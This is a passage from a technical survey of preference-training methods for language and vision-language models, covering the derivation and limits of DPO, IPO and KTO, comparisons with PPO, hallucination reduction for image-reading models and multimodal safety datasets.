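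Even when the principles are published, who should write them remains an open question. Bai and colleagues chose theirs ad hoc for research and thought that a wider group should develop later versions. Mu and colleagues assumed that the relevant people had already agreed on a policy, and treated how to reach that agreement as outside the scope of their work. Ziems and colleagues point out that developers' values can enter a system implicitly, for instance through the filters they use to decide which data is good enough. Readers can see some of those choices in a written constitution, but not the ones already built into the model that interprets it.

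How a feedback model interprets a principle can matter as much as the principle's wording. A model that misinterprets a principle may repeat the mistake in thousands of comparisons, whereas different labellers' mistakes partly cancel out. Lee and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning could amplify biases passed on by the feedback model. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that automating supervision may obscure how decisions are made, and that developers could release models that people have not observed closely enough.

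Narrow questions make such errors easier to find, but they cannot reveal a harm nobody thought to ask about. Researchers can check a judge's answers to them against human ones, as Mu and colleagues did with their 518 replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes recent work on using a small set of good human labels to correct a large set of biased AI labels, and notes that many systems still use some human supervision for this reason. Lee and colleagues recommend treating the judgements of trained human experts who follow strict policies as the standard in medicine, law and employment.

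## Preference optimisation without a separate reward model, from 2023

By 2023 the InstructGPT recipe had been shown to work, but it needed a lot of compute and was awkward to run. PPO-based RLHF keeps four networks in memory, and the policy has to generate new answers throughout training. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, attribute most of the slowness to generating these answers, and add that training is often unstable, especially when spread over many machines. Training is also sensitive to noise in the reward and to how the value function is initialised, according to Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*. A badly trained reward model can also spoil the policy, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

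Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train a policy on human preferences without a separate reward model, a value function or sampling from the policy during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with a loss almost identical to the one used to train a reward model. The method relies on an exact formula for the policy that RLHF would produce if training worked perfectly.

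### The policy that RLHF aims for

For a single prompt x, RLHF maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) · [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ], summed over every possible answer y

Dividing by β, and writing r/β as log e^(r/β), brings everything into one logarithm:

J(π) / β = Σ π(y | x) · log( π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / π(y | x) )

The top of that fraction would be a probability distribution over answers if its values added up to 1. Dividing by their total makes them do so:

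π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Substituting π\* into the objective leaves

J(π) / β = log Z(x) − D_KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which makes π\* the best policy.

Ziegler and colleagues wrote down this formula in 2019, before DPO, and used it to check how close PPO came to the optimum on their sentiment task. They could not use it to build a policy, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Their model had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^113 possible continuations of even 24 tokens. They estimated the optimal policy's reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by e^(r/β), which was practical only while the policy stayed close to the reference model.

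### How the sum disappears

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and subtracting one from the other removes it:

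P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β log( π\*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π\*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

Here y_w is the answer the labeller preferred and y_l is the other one. Suppose the reference model gives each answer a probability of 50%, the rewards are 1 for y_w and 0 for y_l, and β is 1. Then Z is 0.5 × 2.72 + 0.5 × 1, or 1.86, and the optimal policy gives the answers probabilities of 73% and 27%. The logarithms of the probability ratios are 0.38 and −0.62. Adding log Z, which is 0.62, to each logarithm recovers the rewards of 1 and 0. Because the same amount is added to both, their difference is 1 with or without it, so the two answers can be compared without calculating Z.

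What remains is to replace the unknown π\* with the policy in training and make the labellers' choices as probable as possible:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

This is the reward model's loss, with β times the log-ratio in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity an implicit reward, and they subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". They also proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can take this form once a suitable constant is added to the rewards for each prompt. Comparisons cannot determine that constant, so the substitution rules nothing out.

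Training needs only the policy, the reference model and a file of comparisons. The file and the reference model don't change, so software can compute the reference probabilities once, before training starts.

### What one update does

Suppose β is 0.1, and the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's is +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the preferred answer, and about a third as likely to write the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3. The policy therefore gives the labeller's choice a probability of σ(0.3), or about 57%, and the loss is −ln σ(0.3), or about 0.55. If an update moved the log-ratios to +3 and −2, the margin would be 0.5 and the loss about 0.47.

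The gradient, which gives the direction of the update, raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It multiplies both changes by β and by a weight, the probability that the implicit rewards give to the wrong choice:

| Margin | Probability of the labeller's choice | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −0.3 | 43% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
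| 0 (start of training) | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 57% | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Training thus concentrates on the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate under a simpler loss that raised the probability of the preferred answer and lowered that of the other without this weight.

### Answers that nobody compared

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proved that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even if people's choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula, provided that some finite set of rewards fits those choices best. The proof assumes perfect optimisation and unlimited data. Real datasets contain only a few of the vast number of possible answers to each prompt, and with such limited data the two methods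 produce different policies.

DPO's loss depends only on the two answers in each pair. Take a prompt with three possible answers, A, B and C, which the reference model finds equally likely, and suppose labellers compared only A and B. A policy with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% has the same DPO loss as one with 6%, 3% and 91%, because A is twice as likely as B in both. The second policy nearly always gives an answer that no labeller has seen. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.74, compared with 0.20 for the first. PPO would penalise the second policy more heavily, because it applies the KL penalty to the answers the policy itself generates. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticises both DPO and its successor IPO for controlling the ratio between two answers but not the probability of either.

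DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers, so training can make both less likely. Log-ratios of −3 and −6 give the same margin as +2 and −1, and therefore the same loss of 0.55, although in the first case the policy has become 20 times less likely to write the preferred answer. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, cites several studies in which DPO lowered the probability of both preferred and rejected answers, with the rejected ones falling faster. The lost probability can go to answers outside the data.

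Lan gives the example of a pair in which both answers are good, with rewards of 0.95 and 0.91 out of 1. DPO still treats the second as the rejected answer and trains the model to make it less likely. Lan proposes weakening this penalty when a prior estimate of the rejected answer's reward is high.

### When the labels look unanimous

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also found that the KL penalty can stop working. If everyone prefers response A to response B, the Bradley–Terry formula fits best when the gap between the rewards for A and B is infinite. The optimal policy then never gives B, whatever the value of β.

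Few preferences are unanimous, but small samples make them look that way. If 80% of people would choose A, there is a 51% chance that three labellers will all choose it. InstructGPT's team mostly collected one label per comparison, and with only one label, every pair looks unanimous.

Standard RLHF has the same optimum as DPO, but the reward model happens to limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. A reward model never outputs infinite scores, and developers usually regularise it, as Christiano and colleagues did by allowing for random answers. Because it doesn't fit the labels perfectly, the policy stays closer to the reference model. DPO lacks this regularisation because it has no separate reward model, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also notes. Stopping training early can help.

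Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which changes what the policy maximises. Under Bradley–Terry, raising an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 73% adds 1 to its reward, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. IPO uses the chance of winning itself as the reward, so the first improvement is worth 0.23 and the second 0.006. No reward can exceed 1, and the KL penalty always keeps some force. The resulting loss is

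loss = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

where h is the log-ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. In the earlier example h is 3 and, with β at 0.1, the target is 5, so training widens the gap. If h reached 8, IPO would pull it back, while DPO would go on widening it.

For two answers that start at 50% each, with A always preferred, the optimal policies are:

| β | Probability of A under DPO | Probability of A under IPO |
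|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 51% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99% |

In toy simulations with three possible answers and no language model, DPO drove the probability of the answer that won all its comparisons to 1 at every penalty strength, and IPO did not. A real language model uses the same parameters for every prompt and is seldom trained to convergence, so DPO may never push an answer's probability near 1 in practice.

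IPO also has drawbacks. Its target gap is the same for every pair, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out, so training forces a wide gap between two nearly equal answers and stops early on a pair where one answer is far better. The optimum also depends on which other answers each answer was compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by expressing IPO's reward as the probability that an answer beats one drawn from the sampling distribution. This reward is a Borda count weighted by how often each competing answer appears, so IPO, like the Borda count, is sensitive to near-duplicates.

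### Single labels in place of pairs

Many chatbot users will click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but few will compare two answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) for this kind of label, which marks a single answer as desirable or undesirable. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

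Let ℓ be an answer's log-ratio, and z an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which serves as the reference point. With the default settings, the loss is

1 − σ( β(ℓ − z) ) for a desirable answer

1 − σ( β(z − ℓ) ) for an undesirable one

When β is 0.1 and z is 1, a desirable answer with a log-ratio of 2 has a loss of 0.475, and an undesirable one with a log-ratio of −1 has a loss of 0.45. If a crude change to the policy raises the probability of good answers but shifts everything else too, z also rises and the loss hardly improves. Computing z exactly would require sampling, so the software approximates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

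KTO also differs from DPO in how it weights labels that strongly contradict the policy. When DPO's margin is −5, the pair gets a weight of 0.99. When the equivalent quantity in KTO is −5, the example gets a weight below 0.01, so KTO nearly ignores it. This helps if the label is a mistake and hurts if it is correct but hard to learn.

To compare KTO with DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable example. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO did about as well as DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. In another test, on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still outperformed DPO when they discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples and gave the remaining ones more weight.

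DPO and standard KTO both need a reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a version of KTO without one, which saves memory. This version treats every answer as equally likely at the start, so it compares an answer's log-probability with the average for the policy's own answers. The table shows scores after training one model on the same dataset. ORPO also needs no reference model.

| Training | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
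|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 |
| KTO, no reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 57.5 |
| ORPO | 36.5 | 47.5 | 57.1 |

The gain in mathematics is striking, but KTO's own developers produced these results. The version without a reference model was also more sensitive to its settings. On another dataset, a judge model rated KTO's answers above the reference answers 65% of the time and DPO's answers above them 60% of the time, each with a margin of error of nearly 4 points. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no single loss is best for every purpose.

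### DPO against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled test, GPT-2 continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

They then trained a 6-billion-parameter model on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge:

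| Summaries preferred to those written by people | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 61% | 57% |
| News articles, with no further training | 36% | 26% |

Human judges preferred DPO's Reddit summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The judges agreed with GPT-4 about as often as with one another, which supports using GPT-4 as a judge for this task. The quality of DPO's summaries also fell less when the models sampled words more randomly.

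The sentiment result is limited evidence about the two objectives, because DPO and PPO were maximising the same thing. If PPO lost even with access to the true reward, its training had stopped short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues had seen this in 2019, when PPO was well below the best achievable reward after two million samples and longer training closed most of the gap. PPO's position in such comparisons therefore depends on how much computing and tuning it gets. The dialogue test had no strong PPO model. The public one that Rafailov and colleagues tried did no better than a base model, so they compared DPO with picking the best of 128 answers instead, and the two performed similarly.

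Later studies have more often favoured two-stage methods such as PPO-based RLHF, a pattern that Swamy and colleagues set out to explain. The 2023 results are good evidence that DPO can match a modest PPO run with much less compute, but weak evidence that it beats a well-tuned one.

Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a simplified version of PPO on a fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one. It matched DPO on six of seven models and fell clearly behind only on the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. But on models of up to 7 billion parameters, preference training of any kind added almost nothing to SFT, so the two methods could hardly have differed on most of the six.

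### Fresh answers or a fixed dataset

PPO and DPO usually differ in their data as well as their loss. Basic DPO is offline, meaning it learns from comparisons collected before training. Online training collects judgements on the policy's answers as the policy changes.

Ziegler and colleagues tested the effect of the data alone, using PPO and a reward model in both cases. It made no difference for happy or descriptive continuations, on which labellers split 50–50 and 48–52 respectively. For summaries, with 60,000 labels either way, labellers preferred the online model's output 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) The researchers trained few models and warned that chance could explain some of the differences between runs. Still, fresher data also did better in Anthropic's 2022 experiment, which held the number of comparisons constant.

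Offline data probably limits DPO more than it limited Ziegler and colleagues' offline model. Their policy still generated its own answers during training, and the reward model scored them, though imperfectly. DPO gets no feedback on answers outside its preference dataset.

Developers can narrow this gap by running DPO in rounds, with each new policy generating the next answers to be compared. This approach brings back the sampling that DPO was meant to avoid, though in batches. Lan's method has a similar online version. Rounds can also reinforce themselves because each policy determines which comparisons will train its successor. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses this risk.

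### Which methods are in use in 2026

The choice of method now depends mainly on the kind of feedback available. In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues still listed DPO beside SFT and RLHF as a standard technique. In November, Liu and colleagues classed DPO and KTO as methods for offline training on human preferences, and GRPO and its relatives as methods for online training with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks. Chen and colleagues report that PPO remains the usual choice with a learned reward model.

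A team with a public dataset of comparisons and a few graphics processors can run DPO much like SFT, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites its simplicity and stability as the reasons for using it. When a program can check a proof or run a test, it can judge millions of new answers with little computation, so it makes sense to let the policy keep generating answers. DPO has also spread beyond text. Diffusion-DPO, for example, applies it to image generators.

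Several recent variants restore parts of RLHF that DPO had removed. Lan's method and *Margin Adaptive DPO* use reward estimates to treat close preference pairs differently from clear ones. Liu and colleagues restore PPO's clipping, because a model trained with DPO can drift far from the reference model when it trains repeatedly on the same comparisons. In their experiments, clipping greatly reduced this drift, and the resulting models predicted preferences about as well as those trained with DPO or better, but the largest model they tested had only about a billion parameters.

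## Models that read images, from 2023

A vision-language model is a language model that takes both images and text as input. By 2023 such models could hold a conversation about a photograph, but they often described things that were not in it, an error called hallucination. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people check answers to 146 questions about images. Even the best model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-4V, hallucinated in 45.9% of its answers. Several teams tried to reduce these errors with preference training. Such training can fail in a new way, because a model may learn which answers people prefer without using the picture.

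### How a language model takes in a picture

LLaVA, the open model behind much of this research, joins two networks that already exist, one for images and one for text:

1. A vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An image 336 pixels square, with patches 14 pixels wide, gives 576 patches.
2. A linear layer converts these vectors into the form in which the language model represents tokens.
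3. The language model reads the converted vectors along with the user's question and writes its answer.

The image is part of the prompt, so the probability of an answer becomes π(y | image, x). Reward models, PPO and DPO need no new mathematics.

### Why models describe missing objects

The language model has learned from text which things tend to occur together. Streets usually have people in them, so once a description mentions a street, the word "person" becomes likely even if the picture shows nobody. Yu and colleagues measured this effect with the ten most common objects in each of four scenes, such as kitchens and streets. On average, LLaVA-1.5 invented these objects in 22% of its answers across all test images, and in 31% when the image showed the matching scene.

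LLaVA had little training on images to counter such habits. Its developers fine-tuned it on about 150,000 dialogues written by a text-only version of GPT-4, which worked from captions and the positions of objects. Sun, Shen and colleagues point out in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) that some of these dialogues were wrong about the picture.

Even accurate demonstrations can mislead a model, as OpenAI had noted of ChatGPT. If a demonstration gives the time on a clock as 11:20 but the vision encoder cannot make out the hands, SFT trains the model to guess. SFT also includes no wrong answers marked as wrong. Sun and colleagues used a reward model to discard the worst 30% to 70% of LLaVA's dialogues and retrained on the rest, but the model's hallucination score hardly changed.

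### Giving the reward model the facts

Sun and colleagues described their main experiment, LLaVA-RLHF, as the first successful use of RLHF on a vision-language model. They collected 10,000 comparisons for $3,000. Labellers chose the answer with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if the two were tied.

The first reward models were easy to fool because they began as copies of the SFT model, so they read images no better than the policy they were judging and sometimes missed details it had made up. The team gave the reward model facts that the policy did not receive. These were five human-written captions for most images and written explanations of the correct answer for some multiple-choice questions. If the policy mentions a dog and none of the captions does, the reward model can lower the score. The team also deducted reward for wrong answers to questions with a known answer, and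 for length, because longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations.

To measure the effect, they wrote MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about images, chosen because an earlier LLaVA model hallucinated on them. GPT-4 marks the answers from 0 to 6 by comparing them with a human answer and a list of what the image contains. In a check on two models, it agreed with people 94% of the time about whether an answer contained a hallucination. These are the results for models with 7 billion parameters:

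| Training | MMHal-Bench | Conversation (LLaVA-Bench) | Multiple choice (MMBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 1.3 | 81.0 | 38.7 |
| SFT with added human-labelled data | 1.8 | 86.3 | 52.1 |
| The same SFT, then ordinary RLHF | 1.8 | 93.4 | 48.9 |
| The same SFT, then RLHF with facts and penalties | 2.1 | 94.1 | 51.4 |

Ordinary RLHF improved conversation but did not reduce hallucination, because the policy learned to write longer answers. Adding facts from captions and penalties helped, but the team introduced both at once, so the table cannot show how much the captions contributed. More than half of the total gain in MMHal-Bench score came from better SFT data.

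One question asked for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but the motorcycle in the image had no rider. The original LLaVA answered "a woman" and the SFT model "a man". LLaVA-RLHF replied that the image did not give enough information and showed only a parked motorcycle, but went on to discuss what gender the rider might be. Yu and colleagues had people check LLaVA-RLHF's answers and found that 72.6% still contained a hallucination, compared with 80.8% for LLaVA.

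### Correcting the wrong words

Yu and colleagues thought comparing whole answers was a poor way to teach accuracy. Descriptions of images are long, and each of two descriptions may be right where the other is wrong. This makes it hard for labellers to choose between them, and the choice doesn't show which words decided it or what the correct description would be. Yu and colleagues instead asked labellers to rewrite only the wrong parts of an answer, then used the original and corrected versions as a pair for DPO.

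They collected corrections for 1,400 prompts. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and had two to three corrections each. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Yu and colleagues' version, dense DPO, gives the corrected tokens more weight:

log π(y | x) = (1/N) × ( sum over unchanged tokens of log p + γ × sum over corrected tokens of log p )

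Here p is a token's probability given everything before it, γ is 5, and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. Dividing by N keeps the length of an answer from affecting its score.

Suppose the model writes "A woman holds a red umbrella" and the labeller changes "red" to "blue". With one token per word, N is 5 + 5 × 1 = 10. The log-ratios below, which compare the policy with the reference model, are invented:

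| Word | Corrected caption | Original caption | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman holds a | the same in both | the same in both | 0 | 1 each |
| blue / red | +0.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 5 |
| umbrella | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 | 1 |

The first four words cancel because nothing before them differs. "Umbrella" doesn't quite cancel because it follows a different word in each caption. The small difference that remains has nothing to do with accuracy. The weighted gap is (5 × 1.0 − 0.2) / 10 = 0.48. With equal weights it would be (1.0 − 0.2) / 6, or about 0.13, and the word after the correction would offset a larger share of the correction's signal.

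Yu and colleagues started from Muffin, a model with a 13-billion-parameter language model, and trained it in under an hour on eight graphics processors. People then checked its answers for hallucinations of any kind:

| Training | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7% |
| SFT on human-labelled questions about images | 65.1% |
| The same SFT, then ordinary DPO on the corrections | 57.5% |
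| The same SFT, then dense DPO on the corrections | 55.5% |

The corrections clearly helped, but the case for the extra weight is thin, since two percentage points amount to three answers out of 146.

In another test, 200 corrections reduced hallucination about as much as roughly 2,000 of LLaVA-RLHF's whole-answer comparisons. This probably overstates the advantage of corrections over comparisons, because labellers had corrected Muffin's own answers, while the comparisons involved answers from another model, which makes different mistakes. Training LLaVA on Muffin's corrections reduced its hallucination rate only slightly.

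The finished model also invented typical objects less often, in 3.9% of its answers overall and 5.6% in the matching scene. Yu and colleagues stress that this gap is much smaller than LLaVA-1.5's. But both models' rates rise proportionally by about 43% in the matching scene, so the training may have reduced errors in general without weakening the tendency to invent objects that fit the scene.

### Checking one claim at a time

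Many of the same researchers then replaced the labellers with a model. In Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, the comparisons for LLaVA-1.5 come from a larger open model, LLaVA-NeXT:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same question about an image, with identical settings, so that they share a style.
2. A language model splits each answer into separate claims, such as "The clock reads around 11:20."
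3. Each claim becomes a yes-or-no question, and LLaVA-NeXT gives a probability to each reply.
4. An answer loses a point for every claim to which "no" is the likelier reply.
5. DPO trains the policy on pairs of answers with different scores, and the process repeats with new answers.

People agreed with 96.7% of the preference pairs LLaVA-NeXT produced by checking individual claims, though a pair counted as correct even if they thought the two answers equally good. They agreed with 66.7% when it rated whole answers. After four rounds of training, the share of LLaVA-1.5's detailed descriptions that contained an invented object fell from 54.5% to 10.5%. When people checked for all kinds of hallucination, the rate fell less, from 67.1% to 44.5%. A 12-billion-parameter model that judged its own claims had a rate of 35.6%, compared with 45.9% for GPT-4V.

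The researchers also tested whether matching styles mattered, using the prompts from their earlier human dataset. Training on the policy's own answers left invented objects in 10.1% of descriptions. When they replaced the preferred answers with more accurate, human-corrected ones, the figure was 25.7%. They suspect that the corrected answers introduced superficial patterns, which the model could learn instead of accuracy.

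### Training with the images removed

In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested that possibility. They trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, with DPO on 10,000 comparisons, once with the images and once without them. The two versions scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, and the one trained without images may have done slightly better. The model could therefore have learned everything DPO taught it about these answers from the text alone.

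The most serious objection to preference training for vision-language models is that it can fail to teach them to use the picture. A labeller may choose an answer because it matches the picture, but if accurate answers also tend to be more cautious or better phrased, training can lower the loss just as much by favouring caution or phrasing. Reward models have the same weakness. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) reports that they learn shortcuts from the text, which work on data like their training data but fail elsewhere. Its tests remove the images during training or when measuring accuracy.

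Wang and colleagues' remedy is to compare images as well as answers. They take the preferred answer y_w and pair it with the original image m and with a cropped version m′ that contains less of the relevant information. The added loss is

−log σ( β log( π(y_w | m, x) / π_ref(y_w | m, x) ) − β log( π(y_w | m′, x) / π_ref(y_w | m′, x) ) )

Both sides of the comparison use the same words, so only the image can explain the preference. Ordinary DPO allows the model to make the preferred answer less likely than it was under the reference model, and another added term discourages this.

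| Bunny | MMHal-Bench score | Answers with a hallucination | Real objects mentioned (AMBER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.11 | 58% | 75.6% |
| Ordinary DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 74.1% |
| With image comparisons | 2.96 | 42% | 67.4% |

Experts judged the new model's answers at least as good as ordinary DPO's on 89% of questions, but the model mentioned fewer of the objects in the pictures.

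Better comparisons can help too. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) describes a way to build preference pairs around visual cues. For LLaVA-1.5, this halved one measure of invented objects and improved results by 31% on MMVP, a test of visual perception. A gain on such a test is better evidence than a fall in hallucination that a model uses the image.

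### Fewer errors or fewer objects

A model can avoid mistakes by saying less, and Sun and colleagues had warned that short or evasive answers could score well on MMHal-Bench. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, examined four public versions of LLaVA-1.5 that other teams had trained on preferences, using descriptions of 500 photographs:

| Model | Object mentions that were wrong | Real objects named | Different objects per description | Words |
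|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 84 |

RLAIF-V's descriptions were slightly longer than the original model's but named fewer objects. Its scoring rule may encourage this, since an answer loses points for wrong claims and gains nothing for correct ones. No model improved significantly on a score that combines accuracy with the share of real objects named.

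Lee then tested how much of the improvement the original model could achieve just by stopping sooner. Invented objects tend to come late in a description, so stopping early removes many of them. Lee made LLaVA-1.5 stop earlier by raising the probability of the token that ends the text, until the model named the same share of real objects as RLAIF-V. The proportion of wrong mentions fell from 14.4% to about 7.6%, which is 61% of RLAIF-V's improvement. Across two sets of photographs, early stopping reproduced 58–86% of the gains of RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR. On a different test, AMBER, it reproduced only 20% of RLAIF-V's gain, so RLAIF-V's training did more than make the model write less.

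Making the three models write more recovered at most 9% of the lost object coverage, and nearly all the extra mentions were of objects they had already named. Lee proposes comparing models only when they name the same share of real objects, and adding objects that the original model names with high confidence. Adding these objects restored almost all of the lost coverage, with fewer wrong objects than LLaVA-1.5 produced, but more than half of the added objects were wrong. All these models are derived from one released in 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026, though the same test would work on them.

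### Human labels for a wider range of tasks

*Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) notes that comparisons involving images are more complex and expensive to collect than text-only ones, because labellers have to check the text against the picture. For *MM-RLHF* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues collected 120,000 comparisons covering images, video and safety. They selected about 30,000 questions from 10 million, and more than 50 labellers worked for two months. Questions that called for long answers took over eight minutes each.

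Labellers scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, then ranked the answers and explained why. If every answer was bad, they wrote a correct one, and if all were equally good, they deliberately added errors to one, so that each question produced a usable comparison.

The reward model writes a critique before it gives a score. Training it on the labellers' brief comments helped a little, and training it on GPT-4o's expanded versions helped more. When the researchers gave it the labellers' own comments during testing, its accuracy rose to about 90%. Noticing what was wrong with an answer was therefore harder than turning that into a score. Zhang and colleagues then used a form of DPO that gives more weight to pairs with a large difference in reward.

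A 7-billion-parameter model's average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2% to 13.9%, although only one in fifteen training questions concerned safety. Its win rate in a test of conversation rose from 15.2% to 37.2%. Hallucination changed much less. The share of answers with a hallucination on MMHal-Bench stayed at 38.5%, and wrong object mentions fell from 8.5% to 7.7%. Narrower datasets with fewer human labels had reduced hallucination more.

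### Harmless words with a harmless picture

Suppose a user asks "Can I mix these to make a stronger cleaner?" and attaches a photograph of bleach and ammonia. Neither the question nor the photograph is harmful on its own, so a filter that checks them separately would pass both. The model has to identify "these" from the photograph and recognize that mixing bleach and ammonia produces a poisonous gas.

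Safety training on text does not reliably cover such cases. According to *COMIC* (2026), adding an image can lead a model to comply with a request that it would refuse as text alone. *Safe RLHF-V* gives the share of harmful answers for two models, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Questions from | LLaVA-1.5, text only | LLaVA-1.5, with image | Qwen2-VL, text only | Qwen2-VL, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
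| SPA-VL | 21.3% | 40.1% | 4.0% | 10.8% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 4.1% | 23.3% | 0.2% | 12.1% |
| BeaverTails-V | 34.9% | 56.5% | 3.6% | 27.6% |

Part of the increase may have the simpler cause that some questions are hard to answer, harmfully or not, without the image. For example, BeaverTails-V includes a question about how to bypass "the security measures depicted in the image".

The Safe RLHF-V team built the BeaverTails-V dataset for training. As in Safe RLHF, each pair of answers has separate preferences for helpfulness and safety. Unsafe answers are also graded minor, moderate or severe, because people who look at different parts of an image often disagree when asked only whether an answer is safe. The paper refers to human feedback, but it supports its labelling of answers with evidence that GPT-4o matches human annotators, so a model probably supplied at least some of the labels.

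Separate reward and cost models learn from the two sets of preferences. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model predicted 82.2% of the helpfulness preferences, but the cost model predicted only 54.5% of the safety preferences, little better than guessing. The cost model reached 79.3% with 15,000 pairs. Training then maximises reward within a limit on cost, as in the text-only version, but the team had to cap the penalty because training could otherwise collapse.

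On the team's own test, GPT-4o judged LLaVA-1.5 trained with the combined method safer than the original 58% of the time and more helpful 77% of the time. A version trained with PPO on safety alone won 96% of the safety comparisons, while one trained with DPO on helpfulness alone won only 24%. The combined method gave up much of the possible safety gain to keep the model useful. Qwen2-VL's results were more even, at 69% for safety and 72% for helpfulness.

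BeaverTails-V contains mostly images that are harmful in themselves, so it is less useful for testing cases like the bleach and ammonia. MSSBench, which *SafeRI* (2026) describes, tests such cases with 1,960 pairs, each a request and an image, half in a safe setting and half in an unsafe one. A model that refuses everything fails on the safe half. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) warns that over-refusal is a particular risk with images, because the sign that a request is innocent may be a small visual detail. *COMIC* points out that most existing safeguards judge the image and text as a whole, although many failures depend on the one object that the request is about.

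## Models that generate images and video, from 2023

Image generators are harder to train on preferences than language models. PPO and DPO both need the probability of an output, and nobody can compute that exactly for an image from a typical generator.

### Pictures made from noise

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in many small steps. To train one, software adds random noise to a captioned picture, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption, with the squared error of the prediction as the loss. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise, x_T, and removes a little of the noise at each step until it reaches a finished picture, x_0.

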